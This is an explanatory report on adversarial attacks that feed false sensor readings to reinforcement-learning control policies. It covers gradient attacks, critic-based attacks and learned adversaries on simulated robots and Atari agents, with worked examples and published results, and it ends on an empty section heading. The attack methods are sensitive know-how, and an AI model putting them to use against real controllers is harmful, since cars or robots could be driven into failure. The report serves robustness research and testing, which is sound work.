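# Adversarial Robustness of Learned Control Policies to Observation Perturbations, and the Limits of Local Stability Tests

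## What does it mean to perturb what a controller sees?

Reinforcement learning builds controllers by trial and error. A program acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its settings to get more reward. The result is a policy, a function that turns sensor readings into commands and is now nearly always a neural network. Like image classifiers, these policies are vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in their input, which can make a well-trained policy act badly even when the environment itself is unchanged. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, credit Huang and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration of this weakness in policies, in 2017.

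It is harder to find out how much harm such changes can do to a given policy. A tester can take single observations and check how far the action moves when the readings shift slightly, which takes fairly little computation. The tester can also search for a series of false readings that ruins a whole run, which takes much more. The two checks often disagree, and explaining why requires defining some terms.

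### A walking robot

Walker2d is a two-legged figure in the physics simulator MuJoCo. It moves in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. *Walker2D*, Gymnasium's documentation page for the task, lists the 17 numbers that make up the observation a policy receives at each step: the torso's height and angle, the angles of six joints (thigh, leg and foot on each side), and nine velocities. The policy returns an action, which consists of six torques between −1 and 1, one for each joint. The simulator applies the torques for 0.008 seconds and produces the next observation.

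Some policies output a single action for each observation, while others output probabilities over actions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the training algorithm used in many experiments in this field, usually produces the second kind. The network sets the centre of a bell curve for each torque, and the program draws the torque from that curve.

At every step, Walker2d receives a reward of 1 for being upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the torso sinks below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tilts by more than one radian (57 degrees). The return is the total reward over the episode, and the natural return is the return without an attack. A fall lowers the return because the walker receives no reward for the remaining steps. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness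 in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports a natural return of about 4,660 for standard PPO on this task, which corresponds to 1,000 points for staying upright and an average speed of about 3.7 metres per second.

A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by giving a reward t steps ahead a weight of γ to the power t. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps ahead has a weight of a little over a third. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for a policy that starts in state s. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the same sum when the first action is a and the policy chooses all the later ones, so it measures the long-run value of applying one particular set of torques. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of the states, actions, rewards, γ and the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′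 after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

The tables in the experimental papers give undiscounted episode totals. For Walker2d, the observation is nearly the same as the state, since the 17 readings leave out only the robot's distance along the track. If somebody tampers with the readings, the observation no longer describes the state accurately.

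### Changing the reading and leaving the world alone

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) opens with a car that uses its GPS position to plan a route to its goal. If the GPS reading is wrong, the car plans its route from the wrong starting point, and following that route can take it into a wall. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) describes a similar case, in which an attacker adds imperceptible noise to the camera image of an object that a robot arm is to handle. In both cases, the perturbation changes the observation without moving the car or the object. The false reading may come from a noisy sensor or from someone who intercepts the signal before it reaches the policy.

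An observation perturbation changes the policy's input but leaves the true state of the environment unchanged. For example, if the perturbed observation has Walker2d leaning two degrees less than it really is, the policy returns torques for the observed pose, and the simulator applies them to the body in its true pose.

Several related problems have similar names. In one, the dynamics change, for example through a heavier torso, a more slippery floor or a push from outside. The policy's readings are still correct, but the world behaves differently. This is usually modelled as a robust MDP, which assumes the worst transition probabilities from a set. Much of the work called "robust reinforcement learning" is about this problem and offers little on false readings. Other work alters the actions after the policy has chosen them. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware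 Policy Optimization* (2025) does so on simulated robots, including Walker2d, by adding disturbances to the policy's output. Poisoning attacks corrupt the rewards during training, so that the policy learns the wrong thing. This report considers perturbations to observations after training, when the network's weights are frozen.

An attacker who controls the torques can add a harmful one regardless of the policy, but one who controls only the readings is limited to actions the policy would output for some permitted false reading. The effect of an observation attack therefore depends heavily on the policy, particularly on how sharply its output changes as the observation changes.

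Ordinary sensor noise is a milder problem than adversarial perturbation. The standard model of such noise, the partially observable MDP, assigns each misreading a fixed probability. An adversary is not bound by those probabilities and can choose the worst misreading every time.

### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang and colleagues formalized the car example as a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). An SA-MDP is an ordinary MDP with a perturbation set B(s) for each state s, which contains every observation that an adversary may show when the true state is s. The adversary is a function ν that maps each state s to an observation ν(s) in B(s).

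At each step, the adversary takes the true state s and passes a false observation ν(s) to the policy π. The policy draws an action a from π(a | ν(s)). The environment then determines the reward and the next state from s and a, so the false observation affects them only through the action.

The value of a state under attack is still the discounted sum of expected rewards, but π chooses its actions from the observations ν produces. The worst case for a fixed policy is the lowest such value over all adversaries whose observations stay within B(s). Zhang and colleagues restrict ν to functions of the current state that do not change over time. This restriction does not weaken the attacker against a fixed policy without memory, because they prove that some adversary of this kind achieves the minimum.

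Their smallest example has three states and two actions. The second action earns a reward of 1 in state 1, and the first action earns a reward of 1 in states 2 and 3. A policy that always takes the rewarded action has a discounted value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 at γ = 0.99. Suppose the perturbation set contains all three states, so the adversary can show any state in place of any other. It shows state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. The policy then takes the wrong action every time, and its value falls from 100 to 0. A policy that picks between the two actions with equal probability in every state has a value of 50 with or without the attack, because its actions do not depend on the observation.

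The example is harsh because the attacker may swap states that call for opposite actions. Li and colleagues use a narrower model, the intrinsic SA-MDP, whose perturbation sets contain only observations that leave the best action unchanged. Under that condition, they can define a policy that is best both with and without an attack. Whether real sensor errors meet the condition depends on the task. A GPS error of a metre or two may well change the best action for a car right beside a wall.

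### How large a change counts as small?

For robots the perturbation set is nearly always an ℓ∞ ball (read "ell-infinity"). The ℓ∞ distance between two observations is the largest difference in any single reading, so the ball of radius ε around s contains every observation in which no reading differs from the true one by more than ε:

B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i }

The attacker can change every reading by up to the radius ε at the same time, in either direction. The ball is therefore a box, which has 131,072 corners for Walker2d's 17 readings. Some work instead uses the ℓ2 ball, which limits the straight-line distance between the true and perturbed observations. An ℓ2 radius of 0.05 lets the attacker move a single reading by 0.05, or all 17 by about 0.012 each, so values of ε in the two norms are not directly comparable.

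Angles and velocities come in different units, so experimenters rescale the readings first. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) says that normalising removes the influence of scale when comparing how vulnerable a policy is to changes in different readings. In one set of runs, Zhang and colleagues divided each reading by its standard deviation, measured while an unattacked policy ran. On that scale, a budget of 0.05 lets the attacker change each reading by up to one-twentieth of its standard deviation. If a knee angle has a standard deviation of 0.4 radians during normal walking, the attacker can misreport it by up to 0.02 radians, a little over one degree. For video games, where the observation is an image, they used a budget of 1/255, or one brightness level per pixel.

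Five simulated robots recur in the literature. The budgets below come from Zhang and colleagues' PPO experiments of 2020 and 2021. Li and colleagues used the same budgets in 2025 for every robot here except Humanoid, which they did not test. Two older Gym documentation pages, *Half Cheetah* and *Humanoid V1*, describe the goals of those two tasks.

| Task | Body and goal | Readings | Usual budget ε |
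|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One leg in a vertical plane; hop forward | 11 | 0.075 |
| Walker2d | Two legs in a vertical plane; walk forward | 17 | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | Two-legged runner in a vertical plane; run forward as fast as possible | 17 | 0.15 |
| Ant | Four legs in three dimensions; move forward | 111 | 0.15 |
| Humanoid | Two-legged figure in three dimensions; walk forward fast without falling | 376 | 0.075 |

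The budgets are conventions that nobody derived from the error of a real sensor. They also vary between papers, and Zhang and colleagues themselves used a budget of 0.2 on Ant when they tested a different training algorithm. Mohan and colleagues complain that attack settings, budgets and metrics still differ so much between studies that claims of robustness are hard to compare.

### What the attacker knows and wants

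An attacker with white-box access has the network's weights and can compute how the action responds to each reading, which gradient attacks require. With black-box access, the attacker can only run the policy and watch what it does. The strongest attack in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is black-box. It treats the policy as part of the environment and learns from the rewards which false readings do the most damage.

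Keeping the weights secret gives a policy little protection. The 2021 experiments included a "snooping" attack, which trains an imitator on 100 episodes of the policy's observations and actions, computes perturbations on the imitator, and feeds them to the real policy. On Walker2d, this cut the return from 4,472 to 2,786. The same kind of attack computed on the real network cut it to 2,869, so access to the weights gave no advantage there. It did help on Ant, where the return fell from 5,687 to 3,668 with the imitator and to 1,759 with the real network.

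Even in the black-box experiments, the adversary ν receives the true state as input and can change every reading at every step. Few real intruders could do both. The assumption still suits a worst-case analysis, because a policy that withstands the strongest adversary in the model also withstands weaker ones with the same budget.

Most of the literature assumes that the attacker wants the lowest possible return, but an attacker can have other aims. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) considers policies that must also respect safety limits. Its attacker causes more violations of those limits while keeping the reward high, so a monitor that tracked only the return would miss the attack.

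### One action or the whole episode

A local stability test measures how far the action can move when the readings in a given observation, such as one recorded mid-stride, change within the budget. The result may be a difference in torque or a ratio of output change to input change (a local Lipschitz constant). The test can be repeated at thousands of recorded observations, but each result covers only one action at one moment. In a strategic attack, the adversary chooses false readings to make the return of the whole episode as low as possible, taking later steps into account.

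The size of a change in a controller's action can be a poor guide to its effect on performance. A large change in torque while a foot swings freely may have almost no effect. A small change just as the foot lands may tip the torso slightly, and the next false reading can then add to the tilt. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that perturbations compound along trajectories. This doesn't happen when a classifier labels one image at a time.

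Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper describes an attack on a policy that moves an agent through a small grid with a target and several traps. The policy is a table, with no neural network, and without an attack it takes the agent straight to the target. The adversary may only report a square next to the agent's true one. It chooses these errors for their long-run effect, steering the agent into a trap repeatedly and keeping it from ever reaching the target, so the total reward falls without limit.

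Li and colleagues ran several attacks on standard PPO on Walker2d, each with a perturbation budget of 0.05. Random noise reduced the return from 4,662 to 4,628. An attack that changed each action as much as possible, without accounting for later steps, reduced it to 4,507. An adversary trained on whole episodes reduced it to 719, and another learned adversary reduced it to 336. Someone who ran only the first two attacks would have estimated the worst-case loss at 3 per cent, but it was at least 93 per cent.

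The gap is sometimes narrower. On HalfCheetah, the same short-sighted attack cut standard PPO's score from 5,048 to 918, and the learned adversary cut it to −213. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports the same ranking of attacks for an Ant policy trained with a different algorithm, soft actor-critic, which scored 6,583 without an attack, −27 under the short-sighted attack and −1,953 under the strongest learned adversary.

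## How do gradients find a damaging observation?

An attacker cannot try every false reading in the perturbation set at every step, but knowing the policy's weights makes a faster search possible. The calculus used to adjust a network during training also gives the rate at which any number computed from the network's output changes with each input reading. The list of these rates is the gradient. The sign of each rate shows which way to move that reading to raise the number, and the size of the rate shows how much a small move will change it.

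A gradient attack needs an objective to maximize or minimize and a rule for perturbing the observation. The earliest attacks on policies borrowed both from image classification. Later attacks kept the rules but changed the objective, because the largest change in action is not always the most harmful.

### One step

A policy small enough to attack by hand has two readings and one action:

a = tanh(2s₁ − s₂)

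The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. At the true state s = (0.2, 0.1), the sum inside the tanh is 0.3 and the action is 0.291. Suppose the budget is ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm.

Raising s₁ raises the action, and raising s₂ lowers it. To push the action up as far as possible, the attacker adds 0.1 to s₁ and subtracts 0.1 from s₂. The sum becomes 0.6 and the action 0.537. The opposite changes bring both the sum and the action down to 0. Every other false reading in the box gives an action between 0 and 0.537.

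The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does the same to a neural network. If J(s) is the number that the attacker wants to increase, the false observation is

ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇J(s))

where ∇J(s) is the gradient and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1. The formula comes from treating J as a straight-line function near s. If gᵢ is the gradient for reading i and δᵢ is the change to that reading, J rises by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … . With every δᵢ limited to ε, this sum is largest when each δᵢ equals ε with the sign of gᵢ, and it then comes to ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. Each reading adds a term, which is why tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the output.

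For the tanh policy, FGSM finds the exact worst point in the box, because tanh always rises with the sum inside it. In a deeper network, the slope can change sign within the box, so the corner that FGSM picks may be far from the worst point.

Taking the gradient's sign also moves every reading by the same amount, which makes little sense if one is an angle in radians and another a speed. For this reason, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, used the gradient itself, multiplied by a constant, to attack simulated robots through their joint angles and velocities. Dividing each reading by its standard deviation, as later experiments did, also addresses this problem and keeps the budget fixed.

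### Atari, 2017

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM for image classifiers in 2014. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied it to policies for four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the policies with three algorithms: TRPO, A3C and the deep Q-network (DQN). TRPO and A3C produce probabilities over the possible moves, while DQN estimates the long-run value Q(s, a) of each move and always picks the move with the highest estimate.

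An attack on a classifier makes the correct label less likely, but nobody labels the correct move in each frame of a video game. Huang and colleagues assumed that a trained policy plays well and treated its favourite move a* as the correct label. The number to increase was then

J(s) = −log π(a* | s)

which grows as the policy becomes less likely to make the move it would have made. DQN needed a workaround. A very small change to the image almost never alters which move has the highest value, so the gradient of the choice is zero nearly everywhere. For the attack alone, they converted the values into probabilities with a softmax, which gives each move a share proportional to the exponential of its value. While playing, the DQN policy still took the highest.

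In many cases a budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. Pixel brightness ran from 0 to 1, and one level of an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004, so showing the attacked picture on a screen or saving it as a normal image file would round it back to the original. The attacker would have to change the pixel values inside the software, just before they reach the network.

Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation, which is the total change across all pixels. The policy's input was four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so ε = 0.001 allowed a total change of about 28, enough to turn 28 black pixels white. For the same ε, these concentrated changes did more damage than changes limited by either of the other two norms they tested. In Pong, the attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball.

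Gradients from another policy for the same game worked too. The resulting perturbations did less harm than those computed on the target, and even less if a different algorithm had trained the other policy, but the score still fell considerably in most games. The attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) needs even less. The attacker builds a stand-in policy and a model of the safety constraints from recorded demonstrations, which need not come from the target, then uses both to search for perturbations.

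### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. It starts at s⁰ = s and repeats

sᵏ⁺¹ = Π( sᵏ + α · sign(∇J(sᵏ)) )

where α is a step size smaller than the budget and Π is the projection onto B(s), which returns the nearest permitted observation. (To lower a number, the attacker subtracts the step.) In an ℓ∞ ball, projection only means clipping each reading to its allowed range. With s₁ = 0.2, a budget of 0.1 and steps of 0.04, the false reading goes to 0.24, then 0.28, and then to 0.30, because 0.32 is out of bounds. In an ℓ2 ball, the projection shrinks the whole displacement until its length is ε.

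For their Atari attacks, Zhang and colleagues took K steps of size ε/K. These steps cannot leave the box, so they need no clipping, but a reading reaches the edge of its range only if all K steps push it the same way.

Small steps help when the slope changes inside the box. For example, if J rises for the first third of the way and then falls, FGSM jumps over the peak, while PGD can stop near it. But PGD climbs only the hill it starts on, so attackers run it several times from random points in the box and keep the best result. They can also check whether adding steps increases the damage. When Zhang and colleagues went from 10 steps to 50 against their most robust Atari policies, the scores did not fall any further. This suggests that 10 steps were enough for the search, but it is weak evidence if the network's gradients are misleading (gradient masking).

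### Changing the action as much as possible

A robot's policy outputs continuous torques rather than ranking a short list of actions. Zhang and colleagues' maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches B(s) for the observation that changes those torques the most.

They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If μᵢ(s) is the centre of the bell curve for torque i and σᵢ is its width, and the widths do not depend on the observation, the divergence is

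D(ŝ) = ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ²

So MAD maximises the squared change in the torques, with more weight on those the policy sets precisely. A policy that outputs a single action has no widths, so MAD maximises just the squared distance. The attack needs only the policy network, which helps explain why people still use it. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, applies it to teams of agents.

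FGSM and PGD cannot start this search from the true observation, because the gradient there is zero. By the chain rule, the gradient of D is

∇D(ŝ) = Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ² · ∇μᵢ(ŝ)

and at ŝ = s every bracket is zero. The true observation is the bottom of a bowl. D is zero there and cannot be negative anywhere, so the surface is flat at that point even if the policy is extremely sensitive. An attacker who ran plain PGD from s would see no movement at all and might conclude that the policy was perfectly stable. Huang and colleagues' loss does not have this problem, because it compares the policy's output with a fixed target, a probability of 1 for the favourite move, and the output normally falls short of that from the start.

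Any displacement gets the search off the bottom. A random starting point in the box is enough. Zhang and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every step:

ŝᵏ⁺¹ = Π( ŝᵏ + η ∇D(ŝᵏ) + √(2η/β) · ξ )

Here η is the step size, ξ is a fresh draw of standard normal noise for each reading, and a larger β reduces the noise. The first step is pure noise, but from the second onwards there is a gradient to follow. The noise can also move the search out of a shallow local peak.

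The search may still end at a smaller local maximum. In the tanh example, MAD has two local maxima. Lowering the action to 0 changes it by 0.291, while raising it to 0.537 changes it by only 0.246, because tanh flattens out as its input grows. But if the random start raises the action a little, following the gradient raises it further, to 0.537. By symmetry, this happens from half of the starting points in the box. The largest difference that a MAD search finds is therefore a lower bound on the true maximum, and repeating the search can only improve it.

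### Asking what the action costs

None of this accounts for whether the new action is a bad one, an objection that Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) raised to the Atari attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*. Suppose a policy gives its best move a probability of 0.6, a harmless alternative 0.3 and a disastrous move 0.1. Making the best move less likely may only shift probability to the harmless one. Pattanaik and colleagues instead raised the probability of the move with the lowest Q value. For policies with continuous actions, they searched for observations that would lead to a low-valued action, using the critic, a second network that some training algorithms fit alongside the policy to estimate Q(s, a).

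Zhang and colleagues write the attack as

sᵏ⁺¹ = Π( sᵏ − η · sign(∇Q(s⁰, π(sᵏ))) )

where the gradient is taken with respect to sᵏ. The true state s⁰ stays in the first slot of Q throughout, and the false reading enters only through the policy. This matches what happens in the simulator, where the body is in state s⁰ and the torques come from the policy's response to sᵏ. The chain rule splits the gradient into two factors. One is how the action changes with the false reading, which comes from the policy. The other is how the long-run value of being in s⁰ changes with the action, which comes from the critic.

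Suppose that the critic for the tanh policy gives, at the true state,

Q(s⁰, a) = −(a − 0.2)²

so the best action is 0.2 and the value falls with the squared distance from it. The policy's own choice of 0.291 is slightly too high. At that point Q falls by 0.183 for each unit of increase in the action, and the action rises by 1.83 for each unit of s₁ and falls by 0.915 for each unit of s₂. Multiplying gives a gradient of (−0.334, 0.167). To lower Q, the attacker moves against it, which means raising s₁ and lowering s₂.

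| False reading | Action | Change in action | Value at the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1), no attack | 0.291 | 0 | −0.008 |
| (0.1, 0.2), the largest change (MAD) | 0 | 0.291 | −0.040 |
| (0.3, 0.0), critic-guided attack | 0.537 | 0.246 | −0.114 |

The smaller change does nearly three times as much harm because it adds to the action's existing error. MAD selects the other corner, which produces the larger change.

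The critic's gradient is also only local. If the best action had been 0.28, the gradient at 0.291 would still have pointed upwards, even though pushing the action down to 0 would have done more damage (0.078 against 0.066). Random restarts help here too.

### Two wrong objectives

Pattanaik and colleagues did not hold the true state fixed when they computed the gradient. They differentiated Q(s, π(s)) with both slots moving together:

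∇Q = ∂Q/∂s + ∂Q/∂a · ∂π/∂s

The term ∂Q/∂s measures how the value would change if the robot were actually in a slightly different pose. An attacker who alters only sensor readings cannot change the pose, so including this term can send the search in the wrong direction.

For the hand-worked policy, suppose the best action is 2s₁ − 2s₂, so that Q(s, a) = −(a − 2s₁ + 2s₂)². At the true state the best action is still 0.2, so nothing in the table changes. But if the perturbation is applied to Q's state argument as well as the policy's input, raising s₁ and lowering s₂ also raises the "best" action to 0.6, and an action of 0.537 gets a nearly optimal Q-value. One sign step along this mistaken gradient leads to the observation (0.1, 0.2) and an action of 0, which lowers Q at the true state by 0.040. The correct gradient finds the observation that lowers it by 0.114.

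The original attack still worked despite this slip, because Pattanaik and colleagues used the flawed gradient only to choose a direction. They tried random step lengths along it, scored each candidate action correctly, at the true state, and kept the worst. In their experiments on two small control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill), even random perturbations scored this way did more damage than the Atari attack. Zhang and colleagues found that holding s⁰ fixed worked better, and recent code does so. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses an ℓ2 version on HalfCheetah, with code that explicitly stops the gradient from flowing through the critic's copy of the observation.

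PPO is harder to attack because it learns only V(s) and has no Q to differentiate. Searching for the observation with the lowest V(ŝ) is a poor substitute, because V(ŝ) is the value of actually being in ŝ, whereas the attacker needs the value of taking the action π(ŝ) in the true state s⁰. For a walker, the observation with the lowest V might show the torso tipping forwards. A good policy would respond with a correction, and a small correction may do no harm when the body is actually upright. The search also doesn't use the policy network, so it can't account for the torques the false observation will produce. When Zhang and colleagues tried this attack on a standard PPO policy for Walker2d, the return was 4,589, higher than the 4,480 under random noise.

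### A critic made for the attack

A critic left over from training can also give an attacker useless gradients, because even an inaccurate critic can be good enough for a training algorithm to improve the policy. If an attack that relies on such a critic fails, the tester learns little about the policy. The Robust Sarsa (RS) attack avoids this problem by learning a new critic after the policy is frozen.

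The name comes from the data. The attacker runs the policy without interference and records, for each step i, a state sᵢ, action aᵢ, reward rᵢ, next state sᵢ′ and next action aᵢ′. A network Q is then trained to minimise a sum of two losses. Zhang and colleagues define the first as

L₁ = Σᵢ [ rᵢ + γ Q(sᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]²

L₁ is the usual temporal-difference loss. It penalises any difference between an action's estimated value and the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the policy's next action. The target is steadier than in ordinary training because the policy no longer changes.

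The other loss makes the critic smooth:

L₂ = λ Σᵢ max [ Q(sᵢ, â) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]²

The maximum is over actions â in a small box around aᵢ, for instance within 0.05 when actions run from 0 to 1. The weight λ sets how much smoothness counts. Finding this maximum exactly is hard, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with an upper bound from convex relaxation, a technique for bounding a network's output over a range of inputs. They gradually widen the box during training.

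The critic needs L₂ because the attack uses the critic's slope, and L₁ constrains only its values at the recorded actions. Between and around those actions, the network can bend sharply without increasing L₁. For example, it might show a steep drop in value for a hundredth of a unit more torque at the knee, when the extra torque would barely affect the simulated robot. An attacker following that slope would use the perturbation budget to produce a harmless change in torque. L₂ flattens such artefacts and leaves the broader trends. Too much of it would flatten those as well, so Zhang and colleagues tried several values of λ for each policy and kept the critic that gave the strongest attack. The penalty applies only to the attacker's critic and doesn't change how sensitive the policy under test is.

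The evidence mostly favors the second loss, which strengthened the attack on Hopper and Walker2d but weakened it on Humanoid. On Hopper, standard PPO's return was 2,757 under attack with a critic trained without this loss, and 779 with the smooth critic, which was trained with it. The corresponding returns were 2,225 and 914 on Walker2d, and 716 and 1,036 on Humanoid. A tester could reasonably run both attacks, since setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary critic.

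An attacker can learn this critic just by watching the policy run, but still needs the gradient of the policy, or of an imitator, to use the critic to change readings. Zhang and colleagues also combined the RS and MAD attacks by minimising a weighted sum of the RS critic's value and the negative MAD distance. Against standard PPO, the combined attack was somewhat stronger than RS alone on Hopper and Humanoid, and slightly weaker on Walker2d.

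### What happens at the next step

FGSM, PGD, MAD, the critic-guided attack and RS each search for a new false observation of the current state at every step of the episode. The attacks that use only the policy's output ignore the future, which can defeat their purpose. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying et al., 2021) gives an example on a small grid with a good exit worth +1 and a bad exit worth −1. The best and worst routes share a square, and both go right from it. An attack that always changes the policy's action pushes the agent off the only path to the bad exit, so the attacker would do the most damage on that square by leaving the observation unchanged.

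A good critic's Q-value includes all later rewards, but the RS critic learns from runs in which nobody interferes. Its estimate for a slightly wrong torque therefore assumes that the policy will receive correct readings from the next step on. Qiaoben and colleagues point out that both the critic-guided and the RS attack rely on an unstated assumption that the attacked policy will have about the same value as the unattacked one. This assumption can be badly wrong for a walking robot, because the critic's estimate depends on a correction at the next step that another false reading may prevent. On Hopper, Li and colleagues measured a return of 756 for standard PPO under RS and 79 under an adversary trained on whole episodes.

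A critic can learn to expect further attacks. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), a method for training policies, the target for Q(s, a) changes from r + γ Q(s′, a′) to

r + γ min Q(s′, â)

where the minimum is over all actions â that some permitted false reading of s′ could produce. That paper gives a procedure for a finite list of actions. For robots, as Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, describe it, the method bounds the policy's output over the perturbation set and then searches within those bounds with 50 steps of PGD. The bounds may let in combinations of torques that no single false reading would cause, in which case the critic's values come out too low. If the bounds and the critic were exact, an attacker could choose the worst reading one step at a time and still reach the worst-case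 return, because each value would already include the damage from every later attack.

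## How does an attacker plan over a whole episode?

To plan ahead, an attacker needs value estimates that include the damage from its own later perturbations, and it can learn them with reinforcement learning. The policy under attack is fixed, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The attacker's actions are false observations, and its reward is the reward the policy loses.

### The attacker's decision process

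In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved that finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy π is the same problem as finding the best policy in a new MDP. The new MDP has the same states as the old one. Its actions are the false observations ŝ in B(s), and its transition probabilities are

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

The false observation determines how likely the policy is to take each action, and each action leads to each next state with its usual probability. The attacker's reward is the negative of the policy's reward. Observations outside B(s) carry a penalty so large that the best attacker never uses them.

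The worst-case value of each state then satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The V on the right is also a value under attack, unlike the RS critic's estimates.

A walker with three postures (upright, tilted and fallen) shows how much planning ahead matters. Suppose each normal step earns 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so the walker's value without an attack is 100. When the walker is upright, one false reading makes it stumble, which earns 0.5 and leaves it upright. Another makes it lean, which earns 1 but leaves it tilted. If a tilted walker's next reading is correct, it recovers and earns 1. If that reading is false, it falls and earns nothing, and the episode ends.

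A critic trained on undisturbed runs assigns the stumble a value of 0.5 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.5 and the lean a value of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. An attacker who relies on this critic makes the walker stumble at every step, which halves the value to 50. In the Bellman equation, the tilted posture is worth 0 because the attacker will tip the walker over from there, so the lean is worth only 1. The planning attacker tilts the walker in the first step, for no immediate gain, and tips it over in the second.

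The equation has exactly one solution, even though V appears on both sides. If two guesses for V differ by at most d in any state, putting each into the right-hand side gives new guesses that differ by at most γd. This is because, for any given false observation, both use the same rewards and V enters only as an average multiplied by γ, and taking the minimum can't widen the gap. At γ = 0.99, repeating this at least halves the gap about every 69 rounds, so all starting guesses approach the same V, which is the solution.

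In the three-state example with two actions, where the adversary can make every action wrong, a starting guess of 100 becomes 99 after one round and 98.01 after two. It drops below 1 after 459 rounds and converges to the true worst-case value of 0. Once V is known, the worst adversary picks a false observation that attains the minimum in each state. It needs no randomness, and the same choices are worst for every starting state.

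### Training the adversary

A computer can solve the equation exactly when it can list all the states and knows the transition probabilities. A robot's readings are continuous, and the attacker usually has only a simulator. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues therefore used a neural network as the adversary and trained it with PPO. At each step of the training loop:

1. The adversary reads the true state s and proposes a perturbation Δ.
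2. The program projects s + Δ onto B(s).
3. The policy under attack receives the result, ŝ, and chooses an action a.
4. The simulator applies a to the true state and returns a reward r and the next state s′.
5. The program stores s, Δ, −r and s′.

After each batch of steps, PPO adjusts the adversary so that perturbations followed by low returns become more likely, while the policy's weights stay fixed. The adversary outputs Δ instead of ŝ because B(s) is usually a tiny region around s, and a network that output ŝ would first have to learn to copy its input almost exactly.

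Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks in this attack's name because a trained network only approximates the best adversary. An attacker can push the return at least as low as this attack does, and the true worst case may be lower. If the adversary trains badly, the return stays high and the policy looks robust even if it isn't. To reduce this risk, Zhang and colleagues tried many training settings and kept the strongest adversary.

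The attacker doesn't need the policy's gradients, but it does need many interactions with the policy. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a generous assumption about this access, giving the attacker an undisturbed copy of the environment, the policy and all its defences. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) still uses the basic method, freezing a trained policy and then training a DQN to attack it.

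### A grid with traps

Zhang and colleagues showed on their small grid that the weakness can arise without a neural network. The agent earns 1 for reaching the target, which ends the game, and loses 1 whenever it enters a trap. They computed the table of best moves exactly, using a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

They then solved the attacker's MDP, in which the adversary gets a reward of 1 when the agent enters a trap and −1 when the agent reaches the target. The adversary can shift the reported position by one cell. The table gives the right move for each cell, but that move may be disastrous in the next one. For example, suppose the table moves the agent up from one cell, and a trap lies above the cell beside it. If the agent is in the second cell but its reported position is the first, it walks into the trap.

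The game continues after a trap, so the adversary can trap the agent repeatedly. The undiscounted total reward therefore has no lower limit, but at γ = 0.9 the discounted value cannot fall below −10, the value of losing 1 at every step. The policy is weak because it treats every reported position as correct. A better function approximator would not help, because the table has no approximation error.

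A policy with memory does much better. If the adversary is fixed, each true position produces false reports with fixed probabilities, so the agent faces a partially observable MDP. Zhang and colleagues used a standard solver, SARSOP, to find a controller with eight memory states, which earned nearly the full reward against the same adversary. Memory helps because a series of reported positions may not fit the agent's moves, even though each false position looks just like a true one.

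However, the solver computed the controller for a known adversary, so the result doesn't show that the controller would withstand a new adversary trained against it. The new adversary would also have to track the controller's memory, because the controller can now respond to the same false position with different moves at different times.

### Splitting the work for images

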